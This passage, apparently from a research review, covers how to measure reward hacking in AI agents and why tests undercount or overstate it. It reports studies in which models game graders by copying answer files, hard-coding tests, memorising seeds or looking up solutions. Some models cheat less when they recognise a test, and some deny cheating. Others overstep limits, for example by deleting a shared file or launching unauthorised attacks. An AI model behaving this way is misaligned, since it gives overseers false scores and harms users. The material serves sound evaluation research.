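Even a test with fresh tasks gives a limited view of an agent. A few hundred attempts will usually miss an exploit that appears once in a thousand. The measured rate of gaming also depends on how hard the tasks are, how long the agent may work and whether it recognises the test. These conditions can make gaming look rarer or more common than it is in ordinary use.

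### No exploits in 300 attempts

Suppose an agent completes 300 rollouts on a new test and none contains an exploit. If its true exploit rate is g, the chance of this result is (1 − g)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when g is about 1 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 1 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate high enough to produce about 10,000 exploits in a million rollouts.

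For other test sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean rollouts, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean rollouts and 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using an exploit in each rollout, a test of 300 rollouts will miss the exploit 74 per cent of the time. In 1,000 rollouts, the exploit will appear at least once 63 per cent of the time. Developers who use best-of-n with n = 1,000 on a bug the agent cannot fix will therefore keep an exploit more often than not. Reinforcement learning uses far more rollouts than that, and makes the exploit more common once it has earned a reward.

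### Averages across tasks

An exploit rate of 1 per cent can mean that the agent games any given task in 1 of every 100 attempts, or that it always games 1 per cent of the tasks and never games the rest. CAISI found that o4-mini gamed 5 of 498 tasks, which fits either pattern. The table shows how often 300 rollouts would miss the exploit if the evaluator picked tasks at random from a large pool.

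| Tasks and attempts | Exploit equally likely on every task | Exploit certain on 1 task in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 attempt each | 5% | 5% |
| 100 tasks, 3 attempts each | 5% | 37% |
| 30 tasks, 10 attempts each | 5% | 74% |

Using more tasks gives a better chance of finding an exploit that appears on only a few of them. But with only one attempt per task, the evaluator can't tell an exploit that always appears on that task from a rare accident. It therefore makes sense to spread the first attempts across many tasks and then repeat any task on which the agent gamed the test.

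*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post about an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of rollouts on average. It cheated in almost no rollouts in nearly every environment, but often in two of them. The average describes neither group and would badly mislead a developer whose work resembled the two exceptions.

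### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Counting failures misses the fact that two prompts that both produce a harmless answer may have very different chances of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

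Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, and if the largest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail,

ln(1/Q(n)) = C · n⁻ᵏ

for large n. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

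Suppose ln(1/Q) is 10 for the top 1 prompt in 100 and 5 for the top 1 in 1,000. These values correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 150, so a test that sampled one answer per prompt would probably find nothing. Each tenfold increase in n halves ln(1/Q). The forecast for the top 1 prompt in 100,000 is therefore 1.25, so that prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour 29 per cent of the time.

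Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

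Most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific answer directly from the model. An agent's exploit can take many steps and many forms, so evaluators would have to estimate its probability from repeated rollouts, which takes much more compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt, the team predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half, and was correct 75 per cent of the time.

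The formula has no term for training. It assumes that only the number of prompts changes, while the model and the source of the prompts stay the same. But each update to the model's weights can change every elicitation probability. An exploit and a harmless quirk might both have a probability of 1 in 1,000 today, and the method would treat them alike, even though further training would reward only the exploit.

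### Harder tasks and longer chains

An agent's exploit rate can also change without any training if the work becomes harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but the environment also contained shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps, instead of the eight or so an honest solution takes.

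Each task also had a hard version, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks but the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the hard version, up from 12. The table gives exploit rates for six of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
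| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing individually, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who used only the standard tasks would have recorded no exploits for two of the models.

The true rates behind those zeros could also be above zero. Thaman counts each step of a task and each chain of tasks as one observation, which gives 275 per model and an upper limit of 1.3 per cent. But steps of the same task are not independent, and counting each task only once leaves 75 observations and a limit of nearly 5 per cent. Thaman also checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but by the earlier arithmetic, the rules could be missing exploits in up to 6 per cent of such runs.

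When Thaman linked tasks so that each depended on the one before, exploit rates also jumped once the chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can no longer verify its own work. A test with only shorter chains would miss this increase.

Testing an agent alone can also understate gaming. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

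### What the two DeepSeek models can prove

DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6 per cent of its tasks (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 2.6), while R1-Zero gamed 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The two models have the same architecture and pretraining, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards. It trained V3 mainly on example answers, whereas it trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

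The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero also wasn't trained on the example answers, and that training may itself discourage shortcuts. The comparison covers only one finished model of each kind, so it can't show how gaming changed during training.

Thaman found that at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates. At Anthropic, the rate was 3.9 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero for Sonnet 4.5. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also the older model, so better training since then would explain the difference just as well.

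Thaman reports exploit rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for V3 on each of the four kinds of task, but a single exploit in the sample described for one kind would give a rate above 1 per cent, so the decimals may be unreliable. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap between the two models.

### Closing the shortcuts

Thaman then made the environments harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the grader's files, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). The starting rate is higher than the 4.6 per cent average of the 13 standard rates, presumably because it covers a different mix of tasks.

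The models were the same before and after, so the gaming rate fell because they had fewer opportunities, not because they were less inclined to take them. For example, an agent can't copy answers if it can't open the folder that holds them. A low rate in a well-protected environment is therefore weak evidence of what the agent would do in a badly protected one.

### How much work the budget allows

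Evaluators also limit how many tokens an agent may use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, performance kept improving even at ten times the budget typically reported for public evaluations. According to the news site The Decoder, newer models benefited disproportionately from larger budgets.

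In an earlier study of hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, but it warned that its samples were too small to estimate the rates precisely. Large budgets are expensive, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

These studies measured what agents can do, not how often they game a test. A small budget could reduce gaming by cutting off an agent before it finds an exploit that takes many steps, or increase it by making honest work impossible and leaving a short exploit as the only way to pass. The existing evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. Thaman's hard tasks had tighter time limits and more gaming, but they also had more data and stricter checks.

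Evaluators also confuse gaming with capability when they count every pass as a success. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking challenges for the security company Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time but solved the challenge without cheating only 26.1 per cent. They cheated by searching for published solutions and reading answer files left on the test machines.

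Cheating accounted for 37 per cent of passes, or about 15 per cent of all attempts. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a well-known set of cybersecurity challenges. Differences in the models, their internet access and the strictness of the audit could have contributed to the gap.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models game more. According to Rogero's overview, SpecBench, which tests coding agents on long projects, found less gaming in more capable models. ImpossibleBench, which sets coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly, found more gaming in stronger models, except among Claude models. Cursor's audit of coding benchmarks also found more gaming in stronger models, except among GPT models.

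Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. On a long but possible project, a stronger model has less need for an exploit because it can do more of the work. On an impossible task, a stronger model still can't pass honestly, but it may be better at finding a way to cheat. Cursor's audit looked for copied solutions, which a more resourceful agent is better at finding. There, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a known solution for 63 per cent of the bugs it resolved on SWE-Bench Pro.

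What an evaluation misses also depends on how it detects gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch agents that hard-code answers or edit test files. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Held-out tests catch programs that fail on new inputs, so they can miss an exploit that leaves a working program.

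*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits whose use a program can detect, so it doesn't rely on a judge. The resulting rate of gaming is more reliable, but it covers only the planted exploits, so an agent that ignores them and uses a different one would look honest.

### The lowest rates so far

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their competitors on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test by the AI security company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times and counted a run as cheating if the agent interfered with the scoring, met a goal by defeating its purpose, or overstepped a limit. Some of the rates below come from a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти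 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These large differences show that making agents more capable does not inevitably make them cheat often. However, the definition covers more than gaming a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

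The averages also don't show how the cheating was distributed across scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra would average 0.8 per cent whether it cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or in 0.8 per cent of runs in all 25.

A different test of a closely related model was less encouraging. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 when the agents were told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-6 Astra is not the version that Gray Swan scored at 0.8 per cent, so later training may have reduced the problem. A model could also cheat rarely on Gray Swan's tasks but still overstep its limits on others.

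### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Lower cheating rates could come from better training, from tests with fewer loopholes or from models that recognise when they are being tested. Fewer loopholes can explain differences between benchmarks, as the effect of Thaman's hardening shows, but not the gaps in Gray Swan's table, because all the models there faced the same scenarios.

There is some evidence that agents cheat less when they recognise an evaluation. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of rollouts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

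An evaluator who saw only the 7 per cent rate could not tell whether the model cheated that rarely everywhere or had recognised the test. The comparison also gives some evidence that better training reduced cheating, since even without the added line, Fable 5.2 cheated less often than Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.2 might sometimes have recognised the test without being told.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most informative in an earlier experiment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a TerminalBench task with a flawed grader, doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. Being good at spotting planted temptations evidently does not stop a model from exploiting an ordinary weakness in a test.

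cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can use the 43 per cent to correct a cheating rate.

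Measured rates of gaming probably tend to be lower when models recognise that they are being tested. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, planted opportunities for sabotage in real software projects and found that models typically sabotaged less when they recognised the test, with notable exceptions. The models had been given goals that conflicted with their task, so the result may not carry over to ordinary gaming.

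Training has probably made some recent models cheat less, but we can't tell from the published cheating rates how much of the improvement would remain if the models never identified a task as a possible test.

### When a test overstates gaming

Benchmarks of impossible tasks can make gaming look far more common than it is in ordinary work. Suppose an agent games half of all impossible tasks and 1 per cent of the rest. If 2 per cent of its real tasks are impossible, its overall rate is about 2 per cent, while its rate on a benchmark like ImpossibleBench would be 50 per cent. The higher figure still matters to developers who train on tasks with faulty tests.

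Prompts can invite cheating, as when Vaid told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The effect of other wording is harder to predict. Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. With the original prompt, a model gamed a task in 80 per cent of attempts. The rate was 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and 70 per cent when METR asked it not to reward hack. The rates are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 attempts per prompt, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

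Clear instructions helped in Kouremetis's study, where the strictest prompt reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent across the 22 models. A warning seemed to increase cheating in four of them, but the 1,518 audited runs include only one attempt per model, task and prompt, which is too few to establish an increase in any single model.

Knowing only whether a model ever cheats is even less informative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most denied it when asked. The denials are worrying, but that result doesn't show how often each model cheated. With enough attempts, a model that cheats once in a thousand rollouts will also be counted as having cheated.

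Evaluators sometimes remove protections that users would have. For its simulated attacks, AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block unauthorised activity. This was the right choice for measuring what the model attempts, but the resulting attack rate is higher than it would be if it counted only attacks that would get past the classifiers.

False alarms are a serious problem when gaming is rare. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest rollouts and the true exploit rate is 0.1 per cent, the measured rate will be about 1.1 per cent, and roughly ten of every eleven flagged rollouts will be honest. Having a person review each flagged rollout would correct most of this error and take much less work than reviewing every rollout.

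## How can an evaluation predict behaviour under further optimisation?

Evaluators can learn how an agent responds to optimisation by applying optimisation pressure themselves. They increase the pressure in steps and, at each step, record both the proxy score and a *withheld measure* of the intended aim, such as a held-out test or an expert review, that plays no part in the optimisation. Comparing the two as the pressure increases can reveal gaming that an ordinary test would miss, but the results predict later behaviour only if the pressure resembles what the agent will face.

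### A pressure curve for the bug-fixing agent

Suppose developers plan to run a coding agent up to 256 times on each bug and submit one of the patches that pass the unit tests. The evaluators use best-of-n sampling with n up to 256, and engineers check whether each selected patch really fixes its bug.

The table gives expected results for two invented agents. Each succeeds in about half of its attempts on 60 per cent of the bugs and never fixes the rest. Agent A games the tests in 1 out of 100 rollouts on every bug. Agent B games the tests in every rollout on 1 out of 100 bugs and never on the others.

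| n | A: passes the tests | A: really fixed | B: passes the tests | B: really fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 58% | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| 16 | 66% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| 64 | 79% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| 256 | 97% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

Judging by the first row, the two agents are equally good and the tests overstate success by only 1 point. That gap stays at 1 point for B at every level, but for A it grows to 3 points at n = 4, 7 at n = 16 and 38 at n = 256, because selection eventually finds an exploit for nearly every bug the agent can't fix. A's real success rate stops rising at about n = 16, so the developers have no reason to draw more samples.

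The share of real fixes never falls here because the tests accept every correct patch. Other graders produce different curves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities for the true reward, which can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Measurements at two levels of pressure aren't enough to distinguish all four.

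The evaluators can save work by drawing 256 rollouts per bug once and using random subsets for the smaller values of n. The engineers then only have to check the selected patches.

### Curves from real experiments

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for a simulated robot. At each decision, the robot's control model proposed up to 75 short candidate sequences of actions, and a simulator with planted errors chose the best. Across all 60 test cases, the robot completed its task safely in 43.8 per cent of episodes with one candidate and 47.0 per cent with 75. An error-free simulator would have raised the second figure to 49.8 per cent.

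The overall improvement hid apparent declines on some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda, it succeeded in five of ten episodes with 5 candidates, but in only one of ten with 75. Chance could explain much of this drop, because the sample was small and the team picked the task for its strong effect. Evaluators should therefore plot success against the number of candidates for each kind of task, then use fresh samples to retest any that show a suspicious decline.

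*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents' scores on visible and withheld tests during search loops on 30 projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked individual features, while the withheld tests combined them. In a database project, for example, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a withheld test used all three in one query. The gap between the two scores did not disappear with longer search, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

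Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but the gap also includes ordinary incomplete work. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, which is clearly gaming. A program whose features work separately but not together may just be unfinished.

### Three ways to apply pressure before deployment

Best-of-n, prompt optimisation and short training runs can each reveal exploits that the others miss.

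| Method | What it changes | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The choice of output | Exploits the agent already produces | Very rare exploits |
| Prompt optimisation | The agent's instructions | Exploits that instructions can describe | Exploits the optimiser doesn't find or won't suggest |
| Short training run | The model's weights | How fast an exploit spreads under a given recipe | Exploits that spread later |

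With best-of-n sampling, finding an exploit on one bug doesn't make the agent more likely to find one on the next. In prompt optimisation, a language model reads scored rollouts and rewrites the agent's instructions, so an exploit found once can spread to every task.

A short training run is the test that most closely resembles further optimisation, especially if it uses the planned tasks and update rule. Deng and colleagues used a few such runs to forecast onset under other recipes. But evaluators can stop a run too early. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a model to gain administrator access on Linux machines and testing it on 100 held-out runs after every 100 steps. Under the simplest reward, held-out success within 20 rounds rose from 76 per cent before reinforcement learning to a peak of 88 per cent. Held-out success then fell under all four reward designs,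 while success on the training tasks stayed high. A run that ended at the peak would have made more training look safe.

The study attributes the fall to overfitting to the training scenarios. Two of the rewards also included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, and the agents learned to try familiar attacks before they had any evidence that these would work. The bonus lowered held-out success at step 1,000 by 8 points, with or without another adjustment to the reward. Each 8-point difference is uncertain because there were only 100 runs per checkpoint.

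### What prompt optimisation revealed

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning. It introduces three tasks with faulty rewards. The last column of the table paraphrases instructions that the optimiser wrote.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|
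| Hinted MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions | Half the questions hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favours the hint | Choose the marked option, whatever the question |
| Targeted Sycophancy: respond to delusional ideas | The reward favours agreement when the user trusts AI | Agree with users who follow AI advice without checking it |
| Word Chain: link two words through common phrases, then criticise the answer | The grader reads the criticism and may mark the answer down | Call every link valid and express no doubt |

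The optimiser, GEPA, starts with one set of instructions and tries them on a batch of tasks. A frontier model then reads the answers and rewards and proposes a revision, which GEPA keeps in its pool if it scores better on the same batch. Qwen3-30B-A3B carried out the tasks throughout, and Biddulph and Carroll trained other copies of it with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimisation, but it also applied more pressure. In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt fully matched the reward it reached.

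The optimised prompts had the advantage of being readable. Prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the trick, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often used it without mentioning it in their reasoning. In Word Chain, among models that hacked often, a monitor found the trick in the optimised prompt in 93 per cent of hacked cases when the optimiser had been asked to look for hacks, but in the trained models' reasoning in only 1 per cent.

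The default version of GEPA often failed to find the exploit. In both Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain, only one of nine default runs produced a prompt that caused hacking in more than 60 per cent of cases. The frontier models seemed to avoid suggesting hacks, so Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for them. In Word Chain, showing the optimiser the answers of an already trained model helped much more, but an evaluator who wants a warning before training doesn't have such a model.

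A prompt that spells out a successful exploit is therefore strong evidence that the reward is faulty, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that training won't find an exploit. When the prompt does reveal an exploit, developers can fix the task before training on it. The prompt may also omit bad behaviour that the model shows anyway. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions, so there was no need for the optimised prompt to discourage self-criticism.

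All three exploits were simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to have a smaller advantage over reasoning for complex coding exploits, because models often describe such exploits in their reasoning.

### Choosing the withheld measure

A pressure curve can be no more reliable than its withheld measure. *Gaming Without an Attacker* ends with six rules for held-out tests, the first of which is to search task descriptions for disclosures like the one Gemini exploited in the Keccak task.

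Agents can also learn hidden information from feedback. Shao and colleagues cite a task from another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which an agent reconstructed the hidden targets from error reports on more than 400 submissions. They recommend limiting any feedback that reveals the score. Forbidding gaming in the prompt does not replace this limit, because an agent can obey the wording and still write code for the tested cases.

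A secret value is also of little use if it belongs to a short, familiar list. The held-out grids in two of Gallego's tasks had sides of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two, so they caught programs that models had written with special code for sizes such as 256 and 1,024. Random values are also predictable if an agent can find the seed of the random-number generator. In a test that Shao and colleagues constructed, the seed was visible or easy to guess. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one in use, then chose the best option in every round.

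In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) ran into a similar problem when they timed cryptographic code. A program that stored its outputs and returned them for repeated inputs appeared to run 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They now change the inputs slightly on every timed call.

The withheld measure should cover quality as well as validity. In Gallego's study, eight of the nine programs that were fast only in the tested settings gave correct answers in the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original. A check for correctness alone would have passed all eight. Zeng and colleagues give credit on their speed tasks only if the output is correct and the program is faster than the reference solution.

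The withheld measure can also reject correct patches, which creates a gap that looks like gaming. To reduce this risk, Zeng and colleagues base the instructions and the hidden tests on the same source, such as a language specification, and experienced engineers review each task twice.

Even with a good measure, evaluators need to find the cause of each failure. In their audit, Shao and colleagues separate gaming from other faults. In one task, the agent could read the expected answers but ignored them and wrote a genuine program, so the test had a weakness but the agent did not game it. In another, the grader wrongly gave full marks to an empty submission, although the agent had exploited nothing.

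Evaluators usually have to rerun the same task without the shortcut to measure how much it raised the score. A low score on the withheld measure isn't enough, because the agent may have failed for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

Automated tools can do part of this work. Gallego recommends first searching the code for branches that test configuration values, which takes seconds. This search would have missed the multiplication program that ran out of fast storage, because it contained no such branch. Of 53 hand-labelled runs, 38 contained copied solutions. The language model judge that Shao and colleagues used caught 29 of these and wrongly flagged 2 other runs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a judge that detected malicious patches with only 55.4 per cent accuracy. The paper's own audit of SWE-bench Verified confirms exploits by running them.

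### What to report

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much optimisation pressure the agent and the test had already faced, so a report should include at least the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every checkpoint tested, including rejected ones | The best of many scores is partly luck, and a later checkpoint may be worse |
| Attempts per task and the rule for choosing among them | The same agent can have a gap of 1 point at n = 1 and 38 at n = 256 |
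| All feedback that the agent or search loop received | Detailed errors reveal more than a pass or fail |
| Earlier uses of the test, and decisions based on them | A test loses value when developers act on its results |
| Results for each training seed | One run may miss an exploit that appears in others |

Thousands of rollouts from one training run count as only one sample of how training can turn out. Even if five runs with different seeds show no gaming, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of runs that would develop it is about 45 per cent.

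Shao and colleagues also recommend that reports specify which resources the agent could see, which ones the evaluators withheld, and how much of the evidence they audited. Another reason to correct scores for loopholes, according to NIST, is that uncorrected scores penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

### Cost

Testing 100 bugs with n = 256 takes 25,600 rollouts but produces at most 500 selected patches to check across the five levels, which is feasible for short tasks. Training runs cost more, though Biddulph and Carroll spent only about $4,000 on all their reinforcement learning and on running the Qwen model.

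Finding the cause of each failure may be the harder part. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes research transcripts with planted hacks. The median transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. Sampling and better monitors reduce the work of searching transcripts, but nobody has shown an affordable way to repeat full pressure curves over several training seeds for a frontier model whose rollouts last hours.

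### Pressure weaker than real training

A trial with limited pressure may stop just before an exploit appears. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using agents to search for exploits before training, then repairing the environments over several rounds. The developers still audited rollouts throughout training, because the changing model might find new shortcuts, and they set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacking stayed below 2 per cent of rollouts, but this figure excludes hacks that the audits missed and doesn't separate the effects of the early search and the later penalties.

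Repairing a test against attacks by a weaker agent can help protect it against a stronger one. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one agent attacks a test and another repairs it. Repairs made against Gemini 3 Flash cut the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7's attacks on KernelBench, a programming benchmark, from 61 per cent to zero. On Terminal Bench, such repairs cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks only from 39 to 17 per cent.

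Evaluators also need a way to compare their trial with the planned training. KL divergence is a poor common scale, so they can plot the withheld measure against the proxy score instead. If the trial reached a proxy score of 80 per cent and training later reaches 95, the curve provides no evidence about the last 15 points. Even at the same proxy score, the agent may have learned a different exploit in training than in the trial.

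Developers can continue the curve during training by scoring checkpoints with the withheld measure. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this arrangement for 500 training steps, with a lenient grader setting the reward and a strict one used only for auditing. This can detect a gap soon after it opens, but it does not predict one. It is still unknown how closely a short trial must match a long training run to predict that run's exploits.

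### Withheld measures that wear out

Once developers choose checkpoints by their withheld scores, the withheld measure becomes part of the optimisation. They can delay this by splitting the withheld tasks into two sets, one to use during development and one to keep for a single final decision. They can use the known limits on reuse to decide how large the sets must be.

Using two sets doesn't protect against a flaw they share, such as a grader that accepts the same exploit on every task. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend another audit whenever developers change the tasks, the agent, the software that runs it or the scoring. Repeated audits reduce the risk of a shared flaw but can't rule one out.

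### Models that recognise tests

An agent's ability to recognise a test is less of a problem when the aim is to predict gaming during training. Evaluators can use the actual training tasks and graders, so the trial need not look any different from training.

With more optimisation pressure, an exploit is also less likely to stay completely hidden when the agent recognises a test. Suppose an agent games a task in 1 rollout out of 100 when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1 out of 1,000 when it does. On a bug that the agent can't fix, best-of-256 sampling would submit an exploit 92 per cent of the time if the agent didn't recognise the test and 23 per cent of the time if it did. Evaluators would underestimate the problem in the second case, but they would probably still notice it across many bugs.

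An agent that never games a task it recognises as a test would produce the same flat curve as an honest agent, however many samples the evaluators drew. To tell the two apart, evaluators would need tasks that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use, which no current method can guarantee.
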